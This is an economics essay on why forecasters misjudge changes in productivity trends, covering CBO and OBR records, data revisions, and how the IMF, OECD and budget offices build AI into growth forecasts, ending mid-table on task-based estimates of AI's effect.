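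Forecasters missed all the earlier changes in productivity growth, and their errors changed sign each time. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, has long published scorecards comparing its record with those of the administration and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts. CBO (2023) listed changes in productivity trends among the main sources of large errors, along with recessions and oil prices, and said that all forecasters had failed to anticipate them. An earlier edition, CBO (2002), described how the pattern began. In the middle and late 1970s, forecasters kept assuming that productivity would follow the trend of the previous two decades. Productivity growth was by then much slower, so their forecasts were too high.

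### The acceleration after 1995

By early 1996, forecasters had two decades of evidence that output per hour grew about 1.5% a year. Together with slow growth in the workforce, that implied the economy could grow a little over 2% a year, and CBO's projections for the second half of the 1990s were close to that. The economy actually grew about 4% a year from 1996 to 2000, nearly two points faster than projected, which left GDP almost 10% above the forecast by 2000.

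Productivity explains only part of the gap. Unemployment also fell further than most economists had thought it could without raising inflation, so more people were working than CBO had expected.

In a 1999 evaluation of its forecasts from early 1996 and early 1997, CBO found that the administration and the Blue Chip forecasters had mostly missed by about as much as it had. Federal Reserve staff had no obvious advantage either. D'Agostino and Whelan found that they predicted growth no better than private forecasters did over 1992–2001, a period that includes the whole first half of the boom. The administration and CBO made much the same mistake, even though an administration has reasons to hope for fast growth and CBO has reasons to be cautious. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because CBO said that it looks at other forecasts when it prepares its own and that others may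 look at CBO's.

The same forecasters overestimated inflation. If growth beats the forecast because people are spending more than firms can easily supply, prices should rise faster than expected. If firms can produce more with the same workers, growth should beat the forecast while inflation falls short of it, as happened in the late 1990s. As early as 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, saw that profits were healthy and prices steady even though wages were rising, and concluded that official statistics were missing an improvement in productivity. This was good judgment, but cheap oil and imports were also holding prices down for part of that period, and unexpectedly high growth with low inflation does not always mean that productivity has improved.

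CBO eventually raised its forecasts, about five years after productivity growth accelerated. In January 2001 it projected GDP growth of about 3% a year over the following decade and, partly for that reason, budget surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion. Productivity kept growing quickly for a few more years, but GDP grew only about 1.7% a year between 2000 and 2011, a period with two recessions. The surpluses never came, mostly because of later tax cuts and spending.

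Scorecards could not have helped forecasters recognize the new trend much sooner. In February 2002, the most recent five-year forecast that CBO could compare with actual results was from January 1996. The November 2002 edition (CBO (2002)) could add only the January 1997 forecast. Anyone who waited for a scored five-year forecast to fail before believing in the new trend would have waited six years, and the fast growth lasted only about three more years after that.

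### Telling a new trend from a few good years

Forecasters estimate trend productivity growth from yearly figures, which also reflect recessions, recoveries and measurement errors, so they have to judge how much of each change will last. The Congressional Research Service's *Long-Term Economic Growth and Budget Projections* notes that productivity projections are often extrapolations of recent trends, adjusted for the forecaster's optimism or pessimism.

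An average over recent years lags a change in the trend because it still includes years from before the change. Suppose that productivity has grown 1.5% a year for a long time, then grows 2.5% a year for ten years, then goes back to 1.5%. A forecast equal to the average of the last ten years will rise by only 0.1 percentage points a year during the boom, reaching 2.5% just as the boom ends.

A more sophisticated forecaster might update the old estimate instead:

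new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest growth − old estimate)

K is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as lasting. If K is 0.2 and growth comes in one point above the old estimate, the estimate rises by 0.2 points.

| Years since the boom began | Growth in the next year (%) | Ten-year average (%) | Error (points) | Estimate with K = 0.2 (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
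| 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 1.50 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | +0.8 | 1.86 | +0.64 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 2.17 | +0.33 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 2.39 | −0.89 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.3 | −0.8 | 2.07 | −0.57 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.79 | −0.29 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.60 | −0.10 |

The errors of the ten-year average sum to +5.5 points over the boom and −5.5 points over the next ten years, so the bias over the full twenty years is zero. Errors in CBO's long-run record may cancel out in the same way. The 2023 evaluation found that CBO's forecasts of output growth were less biased than the administration's and roughly comparable in overall quality to the Blue Chip consensus.

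In the example, a larger K would always be better, because growth never strays from its trend. Real growth does. With K at 0.5, the estimate would reach 2.25% two years into the boom, but a single freak year two points above the trend would also raise it by a full point. The Kalman filter, a standard statistical method, chooses K by weighing the two kinds of movement against each other. In the simplest version,

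K = [√(q² + 4q) − q] / 2

where q is the variance of the yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the yearly noise. If growth typically strays one point from its trend and the trend itself typically moves by 0.1 points a year, K should be about 0.1, and the estimate will take six or seven years to cover half of a lasting change. If the trend typically moves by 0.2 points a year, K should be nearly 0.2, and half the adjustment takes a little over three years.

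In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2004, published in a journal in 2007), Edge, Laubach and Williams applied a Kalman filter to the data available at the time and found that it described economists' long-run productivity forecasts in the 1970s and 1990s well. They argued that shifts in long-run productivity growth like those of the 1970s and 1990s are hard to distinguish from temporary fluctuations while they are happening.

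This partly defends the forecasters, since a simple rule given the same data would have been about as slow as they were. It also complicates the tests of slow revision, because a forecaster who uses the best possible K will still raise the estimate repeatedly during a real acceleration. In hindsight those upgrades look like a failure to learn, although nobody could have known at the start that the acceleration would continue.

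But the filter works best when trends drift a little every year. A sudden one-point jump equals five or ten years of ordinary drift, and a forecaster who follows the rule will mistake most of it for noise at first. A temporarily larger K might be sensible when a forecaster has a specific reason to expect a break, such as a new general-purpose technology, though forecasters can find a specific reason for optimism in almost any year.

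Even with the right K, it takes several years to be reasonably confident that trend growth has changed. If yearly growth typically differs from its trend by one percentage point, the standard error of an n-year average is about 1/√n points. A one-point change in the trend therefore takes four years to reach twice the standard error, and longer if the forecaster doesn't know when the change began.

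Data revisions also make it harder to recognize a change in productivity growth as it happens. In 1999, for example, US statisticians began counting business spending on software as investment, which raised their estimates of growth in earlier years. The figures forecasters used in 1996 and 1997 therefore lacked part of the evidence for the acceleration in productivity.

Slow learning also affects the economy itself. Edge and colleagues studied this in a model where households and firms plan ahead. When everyone in the model recognised faster long-run growth immediately, interest rates rose and employment and investment fell, unlike in the 1990s, because people who expect to be richer want to spend more and work less now. When people learned gradually, faster productivity growth produced a sustained boom in jobs and investment. If that is right, some of the growth that surprised forecasters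 in the late 1990s happened because households and firms were also slow to recognise the change.

### Waiting for the old trend to return

US forecasters had only recently accepted the faster trend when it ended. They repeated the mistake of the 1970s by projecting the faster growth into a slower period. In 2014, CBO's estimate of potential GDP (the amount the economy can produce without overheating) for 2017 was 7.3% lower than its 2007 estimate. The financial crisis accounts for some of the reduction, but CBO attributed most of it to trends that began before the recession.

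Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), set up in 2010 to produce the government's official forecasts, has one of the clearest records of this mistake. British output per hour had grown by a little over 2% a year before the financial crisis and grew far more slowly afterwards, but the OBR kept forecasting that growth would recover within a few years. The Guardian's *The new projection for productivity growth is 4.6% lower* (2017) plots several of these forecasts against the actual figures. Those from November 2010, March 2016 and March 2017 all predicted a climb that did not happen. In November 2017 the OBR forecast a weaker recovery, cutting its spring forecast of output per hour in early 2022 by 4.6%.

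Over ten years, the OBR lowered its assumption for medium-term growth in output per hour from around 2.2% to 1.25%, according to its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025). The lower assumption still had no strong theory behind it. *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025), a paper from the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, described 1.25% as roughly halfway between the averages before and after the financial crisis, 2.2% and 0.5%.

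| Date of forecast | OBR's assumption for medium-term growth in output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Mid-2010s | about 2.2 |
| March 2025 | about 1.3 |
| November 2025 | 1.0 |
| October 2026 | 1.1 |

*The Missing Link*, from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), blames these errors largely on forecasters assuming that growth would return to its average without examining why productivity was weak. That is a fair criticism of the forecasts of the early 2010s, but assuming a return to the average is usually a good rule. Pritchett and Summers's work on fast-growing countries shows that forecasters often apply it too little. The OBR went wrong by using an average from before the slowdown. A forecaster who had used the average of the previous five years would have done better in Britain after 2010 and worse in the United States after 1995.

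NIESR says the optimism also contributed to missed targets for government debt, and that chancellors tried to tighten budgets in response.

### The November 2025 downgrade

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (November 2025) cut the medium-term assumption for productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%. This was smaller than the 0.5-point cut of 2017, but the OBR counted five other forecasts in which it had lowered cumulative five-year growth in trend productivity by a similar amount or more.

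The OBR expected weaker productivity growth partly because of recent data and partly for structural reasons. Official figures showed that output per hour had fallen by an average of 0.5% a year between the second quarters of 2023 and 2025. Alternative estimates, which corrected for problems with the survey of workers, suggested a small rise, no faster than in the 2010s. The longer the weakness lasted after the pandemic and the energy crisis, the less likely it was that those shocks had caused it. The structural reasons were that trade was no longer growing relative to GDP, sectors such as finance and manufacturing were contributing less to productivity growth, and an ageing population was moving workers into health and social care, where output per hour is lower.

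The OBR's new forecast still included a recovery, with trend growth rising from an estimated 0.3% in 2024 to 1.0% in 2030, compared with an average of 0.6% in 2010–19. The OBR attributed the recovery partly to AI and partly to the fading effects of past shocks, which it had also expected in earlier forecasts. The downgrade brought its forecast closer to those of the Bank of England, the IMF and others, though it remained at the top of their range. The OBR published a paper explaining its reasons, so there is little cause to suspect that it simply copied the other forecasters.

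The OBR's forecast of the level of potential output in 2029 barely changed, even though it lowered its forecast of growth. Revised statistics and stronger recent growth had raised its estimate of potential output in 2025 by 1.1%, and slower forecast growth over the next four years roughly offset this. The growth rate alone would have suggested that the OBR had become much gloomier about the future size of the economy.

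The OBR's next annual evaluation, the *Forecast evaluation report* of June 2026, came too early to test the downgrade. It compared forecasts for the 2024–25 financial year with actual results. Real GDP growth was lower than the March 2023 forecast and higher than the March 2024 forecast, and the OBR attributed most of the differences to the 2022 energy price shock. A wrong trend would matter most over five years, but for that horizon the OBR evaluated a scenario from July 2020 instead of its March 2020 forecast, which it had made before the scale of the pandemic was clear.

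### Then the past changed

In September 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published new estimates of hours worked going back to 1997. The earlier estimates relied on the hours people reported in a survey. The new method subtracts holidays, sickness and other absences from usual hours, and it produces lower totals. If output was the same, people were more productive than the earlier statistics had shown.

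The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, puts average growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 at 1.0% a year, up from 0.4% under the old method. A forecast of 2.2% a year for the whole period would have been 1.8 percentage points too high on the old figures and 1.2 points too high on the new ones, so a third of the error came from the old method. The OBR says its past forecasts now look less over-optimistic in some years.

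When the OBR adopted its 1.0% forecast in November 2025, it was predicting that British productivity would grow faster than it had over the previous fifteen years. In the revised data, 1.0% is the average growth rate for those years.

The revision does little to improve the OBR's record on GDP. It raised estimated GDP growth over 2010–24 by only 0.1 percentage points a year, and growth in output per worker from 0.6% to 0.7%. If the OBR overpredicted productivity by less than it seemed to, but the revised GDP figures were about as weak, then its forecasts of hours worked must look worse. Tax revenue depends on what people produce and earn, which the revision barely changed. The new method also assumes that workers take all the holiday they are entitled to, a strong assumption that the ONS is still investigating.

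The latest figures point to faster growth. ONS (2026) estimates that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5% higher than a year earlier and 8.8% above its 2019 average. With the old hours data, it was only 3.4% above 2019. Over about seven years, that is roughly 1.2% a year with the new data and 0.5% with the old. A forecaster choosing between these two trends would first have to decide which hours data to trust.

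The OBR finished its October forecast before the revisions came out and has said it will consider them in the next one. It did not change its forecast for underlying total factor productivity growth (output growth not explained by more labour or capital), which reaches 0.8% in 2030. Its forecast for output per hour rose slightly, mainly because of stronger business investment.

The OBR also looked for early signs of AI in individual industries. Output per worker in information and communication grew 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 5.6% in 2016–19. But growth also rose in hotels and restaurants, from 1.1% to 3.2%, and in wholesale and retail, from 1.2% to 2.4%. The OBR thinks AI has probably affected those industries less so far. Six quarters of data are too few to tell whether growth rose for different reasons in the two groups.

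### What US productivity is doing now

US data show a stronger pickup. In early November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that output per hour in nonfarm business had risen at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annualised rate is the growth there would be over a year if the quarter's pace continued. A month later, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.9%, the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020.

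That revision of 1.3 points is larger than the shift from 1.5% to 2.5% in the example above. The actual rise over the quarter only went from about 0.9% to about 1.2%, but annualising multiplies the difference by four. Growth over the full year is a steadier guide, and it went from 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4% in the revised release.

Output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. If a change in trend had caused the extra 0.8 percentage points, it would already have raised output per hour about 5% above its old path.

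There are reasons to be cautious about this rise. If yearly growth strays about one point from its trend, an average over nearly seven years is uncertain by about 0.4 points, so the rise is about twice what chance would typically produce. That would be fairly strong evidence if someone had predicted the break in advance. The period also begins just before the pandemic, when many low-paid service workers lost their jobs and average output per hour jumped. Unlike the earlier figure, it does not yet cover a full business cycle. BLS puts average growth since 1947 at 2.2%, so 2.3% looks like an acceleration only by comparison with the weak years before it.

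AI cannot explain all of the productivity gain since 2019, because that period began three years before ChatGPT appeared. Growth has also been spread differently across industries than in the 1990s, when much of the early gain came from factories that made computers and chips. Manufacturing output per hour fell 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019.

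Recent data are somewhat encouraging on the test from the 1990s, which looks for fast growth with low cost pressure. BLS reports that unit labour costs, the wage bill per unit of output, rose 1.8% over the year. That fits an economy producing more per worker without overheating, although higher energy prices currently make overall inflation a poor guide.

The updating rule gives a rough idea of how much a mechanical forecaster would have raised its estimate of trend productivity growth. If the estimate had been 1.5% at the end of 2019 and actual growth had been 2.3% every year since, the estimate would now be about 1.9% with K at 0.1 and about 2.1% with K at 0.2, an increase of about half a point either way.

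Official forecasts of long-run GDP growth have moved less. In 2025, CBO and the Federal Reserve both expected about 1.8% a year, according to the American Action Forum's *How CBO's Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts* (2025). By June 2026, the Fed's policymakers had raised their forecast to 2%. In February 2026, CBO (2026) projected that potential GDP would grow 2.1% a year in 2026–30 but only 1.8% a year in 2031–36, because it expected productivity growth to slow again.

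GDP forecasts understate how much forecasters have changed their minds about productivity, though, because a smaller workforce can offset a higher productivity forecast. In January, CBO (2026) said that changes in immigration policy would slow labour force growth, while adoption of generative AI would help productivity. Taking these and other forces into account, it forecast average GDP growth of 1.8% a year in 2027–28.

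If the pickup in productivity growth lasts, CBO's expectation of a slowdown after 2030 will have repeated the mistake of its 1996 forecasts, which projected the old trend into a new period. If the pickup fades, CBO will have been right to apply the lesson of 2001. CBO can't know yet which will happen, and its first five-year forecast beginning in 2026 can't be scored until 2031.

The administration is more optimistic. The American Action Forum reported that the White House budget office expected growth to average 2.9% a year in the long run. Since 2019, output in nonfarm business has grown 2.7% a year, with 2.3% from productivity and 0.4% from hours. If hours keep growing at that pace, reaching 2.9% would take productivity growth of about 2.5% a year for a decade, faster than the average of the past seven years. With fewer immigrants joining the workforce, productivity would probably have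 to grow even faster.

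## How official forecasts treat AI today

The White House's long-run figure depends on a lasting rise in productivity growth, and AI is an obvious possible source. Most official forecasters count on much less. In their central forecasts, AI raises growth mainly through companies' heavy spending on data centres and chips. The forecasters add little for people producing more with AI tools, and in July 2026 IMF staff added nothing.

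### Spending now, productivity later

When a company builds a data centre, the spending counts towards that year's GDP as investment, even if the centre never makes any money. This is called the demand channel. Statisticians subtract imports, such as foreign-made chips, because GDP measures only what the country produces.

The effect on growth depends on how much the spending changes from one year to the next. Take an invented economy with a GDP of 1,000, where half of all data centre spending goes on imports and nothing else changes:

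| Year | Data centre spending | Part produced at home | Contribution to growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 22 | 11 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 22 | 11 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | −0.6 |

In year 3, spending is still at its record level but adds nothing to growth. By year 4, both spending and GDP have fallen back to where they started.

Under the productivity channel, people produce more per hour because they have better tools. If AI raised output per hour by 0.3% a year for four years and hours stayed the same, GDP would end up about 1.2% higher than otherwise and stay there. These gains take longer to begin because firms have to change how they work. Xinhua reports that, according to the OECD, most firms that have adopted AI have yet to reorganise their business processes around it.

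AI investment adds less to demand in a country that buys its chips abroad. In the first quarter of 2026, US business investment in equipment and intellectual property was strong, but imports surged and consumer spending softened. The economy grew at an annualised 2.1%, below the 2.5% that the IMF had projected in April. Imports and exports cancel out for the world as a whole, so a data centre boom adds more to world growth than the US figures alone suggest.

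As in the late 1990s, prices give some evidence of whether AI is raising growth through demand or productivity, since extra demand tends to push prices up. In July the IMF said that strong AI-driven activity was adding to price pressures. The OECD has found the same in the supply chain, according to *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* (冯, 2026). Since 2024 the boom has raised demand for AI hardware, power equipment and building materials faster than suppliers could expand, and the prices of several key products have risen. A demand boom would produce price rises like these, but they don't rule out productivity gains in the firms that use the finished data centres.

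### The IMF's assumptions, edition by edition

In January 2026, IMF staff estimated that technology spending had added 0.3 percentage points to US growth in 2025, roughly a seventh of that year's 2.1%. They expected this boost to moderate in 2027 but still offset some of the drag from lower immigration and slower consumer spending.

In the April edition, which was mostly about the war in the Middle East, the IMF listed a reassessment of expected AI productivity gains among the main downside risks.

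The clearest statement is in the July update, where IMF staff assumed that the AI-driven technology cycle would moderate and that there would be "no exogenous boost to productivity growth". An exogenous boost is one that forecasters add by their own decision.

In October the IMF's staff again assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate, as Kurtenbach reported. But continued strong investment in AI infrastructure was also largely responsible for that edition's slight improvement in the world forecast, according to Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) lists technology investment, along with consumption and fiscal policy, as a support for US growth. The IMF raised its forecast of US growth in 2027 from 2.0% in January to 2.2% in July and 2.3% in October, though in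 each of those editions its staff expected the technology boom to cool.

So far the boom has lasted longer than the IMF assumed. World growth in the first quarter of 2026 was 3.0% at an annualised rate, against the 2.7% that the IMF had expected, and much of the surprise came from a few economies closely tied to the technology supply chain. This looks a little like the OBR repeatedly expecting British productivity to recover, but the IMF's assumption is much safer because no investment boom can raise growth for ever. In the invented economy, spending stops adding to growth once it stops rising.

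It would also be hard to score, because "moderate" could mean that spending rises more slowly, stays level or falls. If half of US data centre spending went on imports, a rise in the total of 0.6% of GDP would add 0.3 percentage points to growth, a rise of 0.2% of GDP would add 0.1 points, and a fall of 0.6% of GDP would subtract 0.3 points.

### What "no exogenous boost" leaves in

A forecast can include some productivity gains from AI even if the forecaster adds nothing for them. Economists start from recent data, so if AI has already made American firms more productive, a forecast that carries recent productivity growth forward will include that gain. In July the IMF named "productivity strength" as one of the things supporting US growth, but nobody knows how much of that strength is due to AI.

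Investment also raises output per hour directly, because each worker has more equipment to use. This effect, called capital deepening, occurs even if total factor productivity doesn't change. *Miracle or Myth*, an OECD working paper, estimates that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth and, with capital deepening included, 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker or hour. IMF country desks also draw on national authorities' forecasts, some of which now include AI gains.

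AI also affects forecasts through share prices. In January the IMF warned that if AI's productivity gains disappointed, technology companies would cut investment, share prices would fall, and households would feel poorer and spend less. Investment and share prices are high now partly because investors expect those gains. The baseline therefore includes spending that depends on this expectation, although it adds no explicit productivity boost from AI. If investors stopped expecting the gains, growth could fall short of the forecast even though the forecast assumed none.

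### What the other institutions assume

The OECD's projections seem to account for AI only in part. Xinhua reports that in December the OECD said the boom in AI investment and related trade was lifting growth. It also said AI could raise productivity by more than the OECD currently projects. This suggests that its projections already include some gain, though the OECD may only have meant that AI is an upside risk.

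The two budget offices, CBO and the OBR, have more reason to take a position on AI productivity, because they forecast further ahead and a small change in trend growth has a large effect on projected debt. Both assume AI will raise productivity somewhat. The OBR took that position in November 2025 and probably still held it in October 2026, when it left its path for total factor productivity unchanged.

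Central banks forecast two or three years ahead, a period in which demand matters more than slow gains in productivity. At the Federal Reserve, each policymaker submits a growth rate without splitting it into hours and productivity, so readers can't work out an AI assumption from the published medians.

| Body | Date | How AI enters the central forecast | Growth figure it feeds into |
|---|---|---|---|
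| IMF | July 2026 | AI technology cycle moderates; no exogenous boost to productivity | World: 3.0% in 2026, 3.4% in 2027 |
| IMF | October 2026 | AI demand moderates | World: 3.1% in 2026, 3.4% in 2027 |
| OECD | December 2026 | AI investment and trade lift growth now; productivity gains could exceed those projected | World: 3.2% in 2026, 3.3% in 2027 and 2028 |
| CBO | January–February 2026 | Generative AI helps productivity | US potential GDP: 2.1% a year in 2026–30, 1.8% in 2031–36 |
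| OBR | October 2026 | AI provides part of the recovery in trend productivity | UK output per hour: 1.1% a year in the medium term |
| Federal Reserve | June 2026 | Left to each policymaker | US GDP: 2.0% a year in the long run |

The growth figures cover the whole economy, so they also depend on population, energy prices and other factors. CBO can therefore project slower growth after 2030 even though it expects AI to help.

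### The upside and downside scenarios

Forecasters have put most of their numbers for AI into scenarios outside the baseline.

| Source | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2026 | Firms adopt AI rapidly | World growth up by as much as 0.3 points in 2026, and by 0.1 to 0.8 points a year in the medium term |
| IMF, October 2025 | Financial conditions tighten, including a moderate fall in AI share prices | World growth down 0.4 points in 2026 |
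| OECD, December 2026 | People and firms use AI more widely and intensively | Productivity growth up by 0.2 to 0.6 points a year |
| OECD, December 2026 | Energy prices stay high, shares fall further and investors demand more for taking risk | World growth down about 0.7 points in 2027 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | US shares fall 20%, uncertainty jumps, credit costs rise and data centre investment pauses | World GDP down 1.3% in the first year |

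The IMF's medium-term range for AI's boost to annual growth is wide, from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. After five years, the low end would leave the world economy about 0.5% larger than in the baseline, and the high end about 4% larger. IMF staff said the result would depend on how fast firms adopt AI and how well countries prepare for it, for example with enough electricity and programmes to help workers change jobs.

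Even the bottom of that range is above zero, yet the July baseline included no boost. That may be defensible if the baseline forecasts the most likely outcome, because the range assumes rapid adoption, which may not happen. A forecast of the average outcome should include part of the gain and allow for the chance of a crash. The IMF's two scenarios for 2026, 0.3 points up and 0.4 points down, would roughly cancel if they were equally likely. In the medium term they probably wouldn't, because a crash lowers growth for a year or two, while a productivity gain can continue. If AI added 0.8 points a year, it would make up a loss of 0.4% of GDP in six months, but at 0.1 points a year it would take four years.

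The downside figures include more than the effect of an AI crash. The IMF's 0.4-point loss comes from a general tightening of financial conditions, of which AI shares are one part. The OECD combined its fall in share prices with high energy prices. Its chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, called this a huge shock if everything happened together, but stressed that it was not the baseline. AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026) puts the further loss in 2028 at 0.6 points, which would leave world GDP about 1.3% lower after two years.

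Bloomberg's scenario, which 冯 reports alongside the OECD's, is closer to a pure AI bust because it includes a pause in building data centres. The loss would be 1.3% of world GDP, or about $1.6 trillion, and US growth would almost stop. Bloomberg's analyst, Ana Galvao, added that the damage could be greater if banks got into trouble.

A crash could also reduce AI's later contribution to productivity. The OECD argues that disappointing profits would lower share prices and raise borrowing costs, so companies would delay or cancel data centres, leaving less computing power for developing and using AI. The problem is worse because the hardware ages quickly. According to the OECD, the computing performance that a dollar buys in the most advanced AI chips has been rising 49% a year. At that rate, new chips would provide about 2.2 times as much computing for the same money after two years, and a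 company that had borrowed against its old chips would have much weaker collateral.

American productivity kept growing quickly for a few years after the 1990s investment boom ended, so a crash in AI investment would be poor evidence, at least at first, that AI had failed to raise productivity.

The OECD also modelled serious AI failures in the United States, from faulty AI in business software to AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure. A single event could cost between $11 billion and $85 billion. The top figure is about a twentieth of the loss in Bloomberg's scenario. The OECD was less sure about indirect effects. Banks hit by cyberattacks have sometimes lost deposits and cut lending, but it isn't clear that AI failures would have the same result.

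### The autumn sell-off

Share prices have fallen a long way since the IMF finished its October forecast. On 5 November the Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, the day the OECD published its outlook, and closed slightly below its 5 November level.

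These falls don't yet match any of the downside scenarios. Bloomberg's scenario has US shares in general falling 20%. The Nasdaq has fallen a little over half that much, and technology shares usually move more than the wider market. The OECD's scenario assumes a further fall from prices that were already lower. The IMF's October baseline is more exposed because its staff had not seen the sell-off. If companies now find it harder to borrow for data centres, the moderation that IMF staff have assumed all year may finally happen, possibly more abruptly than they expected.

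Galvao thought a sharp reversal in AI investment was becoming more likely, as shares fell, financing tightened and political opposition to data centres grew. But shares can fall for months before construction slows, since companies usually finish projects they have started. Any effect will probably first appear in the official growth figures for 2027.

### Why old optimism isn't optimism about AI

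The IMF's growth forecasts for three to five years ahead were typically about half a percentage point too high. That record can't show that official forecasters will be too optimistic about AI as well, because the errors that Celasun and colleagues measured ended in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. If a baseline includes almost no productivity gains from AI, there is almost no optimism about those gains to correct.

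It helps to split the forecast error into two parts:

error = (growth from everything else − forecast of everything else) + (AI's contribution − forecast of AI's contribution)

Suppose a forecaster predicts 3.0% growth five years ahead, adds nothing for AI and is half a point too optimistic about everything else, which therefore produces growth of only 2.5%. The error then depends on what AI does:

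| AI's contribution (points) | Outturn (%) | Forecast (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 | +0.3 |

If AI adds 0.2 points, growth falls short of the forecast even though the forecaster underestimated AI. If it adds 0.5 points, the forecast matches actual growth because two errors cancel out. In either case, anyone who checks only the headline figure in 2031 could easily draw the wrong conclusion about AI. They would also need the forecaster's assumption for AI and a separate estimate of its actual contribution, and the estimate may be harder to get.

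If AI disappoints, forecasts that include gains from it will repeat the OBR's old pattern of expecting a recovery that doesn't come, with AI as the new explanation. For the next year or two, most baselines include AI mainly as investment demand. The risk there is a fall in spending, which forecasters could miss as easily as any other downturn.

These differences also matter when adding an AI boost to an official forecast. Adding half a percentage point to the OBR's 1.1% would count part of AI's effect twice. Adding it to the IMF's July baseline would double-count less, but it would still double-count any AI gains already in recent productivity data, and any optimism in the baseline would carry over to the total.

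## How estimates of AI's effect on growth are built

Official baselines include little explicit gain from people producing more with AI, so figures for that gain come from separate estimates, which vary enormously. In the best-known low estimate, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, while in some growth models whole economies can grow 30% a year. Most estimates at or below about two points a year come from the same short multiplication and differ because economists put different numbers into it.

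### Multiplying three numbers

The task-based method treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as checking an invoice, laying bricks or answering a customer's email. Economists estimate what share of those tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each, and then multiply:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × cost saving per task × labour's share of costs

The calculation includes labour's share of costs because AI is assumed to save workers' time and leave the cost of buildings and machines unchanged. Suppose AI affects 10% of tasks and cuts the labour cost of each by 30%, and labour makes up 60% of costs. The economy can produce the same output for 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 1.8% less, and productivity rises by about that much. The calculation rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, and it is most accurate when the savings are small. The gain is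 a one-off rise in the level of productivity, which adds about 0.18 percentage points to growth each year if spread evenly over ten years.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the method to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took the share of tasks exposed to AI, 19.9%, from earlier research that rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23% of those tasks within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, traces that figure to Svanberg and colleagues' 2024 study of software that interprets images. The saving per task, 27%, came from early experiments with call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks. Labour made up 57% of costs in the exposed tasks.

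0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

Acemoglu estimates a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. His inputs describe AI models from 2023 and earlier, so the estimate is now mostly of historical interest, but later economists have used his framework with different numbers.

### From 0.7% to 20%

The largest change came in December 2025 with *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), which reports an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did work tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and a $15 bonus if it was good. Excluding bonuses, those with AI earned 81% more per minute because they finished faster.

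Newer models helped more. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%, and Merali assumed that this would continue. After five years, the middle of the decade, a worker with AI would be 1.813 / 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as productive as one without, a boost of 175%. Merali used that figure as the average for the whole decade:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

That is a gain of about 20% over ten years, or 1.8 points a year, roughly 28 times Acemoglu's.

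Merali's calculation drops one of Acemoglu's four factors, the 23% of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, on the grounds that running AI models costs almost nothing compared with professional wages and is getting cheaper. That is a good argument about the price of computing, but a firm also has to connect the AI to its own systems, check its work and reorganise jobs around it, and those costs don't fall at the same speed. Without the factor, the calculation in effect assumes that every firm uses AI on every exposed task.

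Merali also used a productivity increase where Acemoglu used a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175% more productive does an hour's work in about 22 minutes, a saving of 64%. A saving can't exceed 100%, so the most the original formula could give is 0.199 × 1 × 0.57 = 11.3%, even if AI did every exposed task without any labour. No saving could therefore produce 20%.

Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows what drives the gap:

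| Change | Calculation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.7% |
| Use the time saving in Merali's experiment (45%) | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.448 × 0.57 | 1.2% |
| Add five years of better models (64%) | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.637 × 0.57 | 1.7% |
| Drop the profitability factor | 0.199 × 0.637 × 0.57 | 7.2% |
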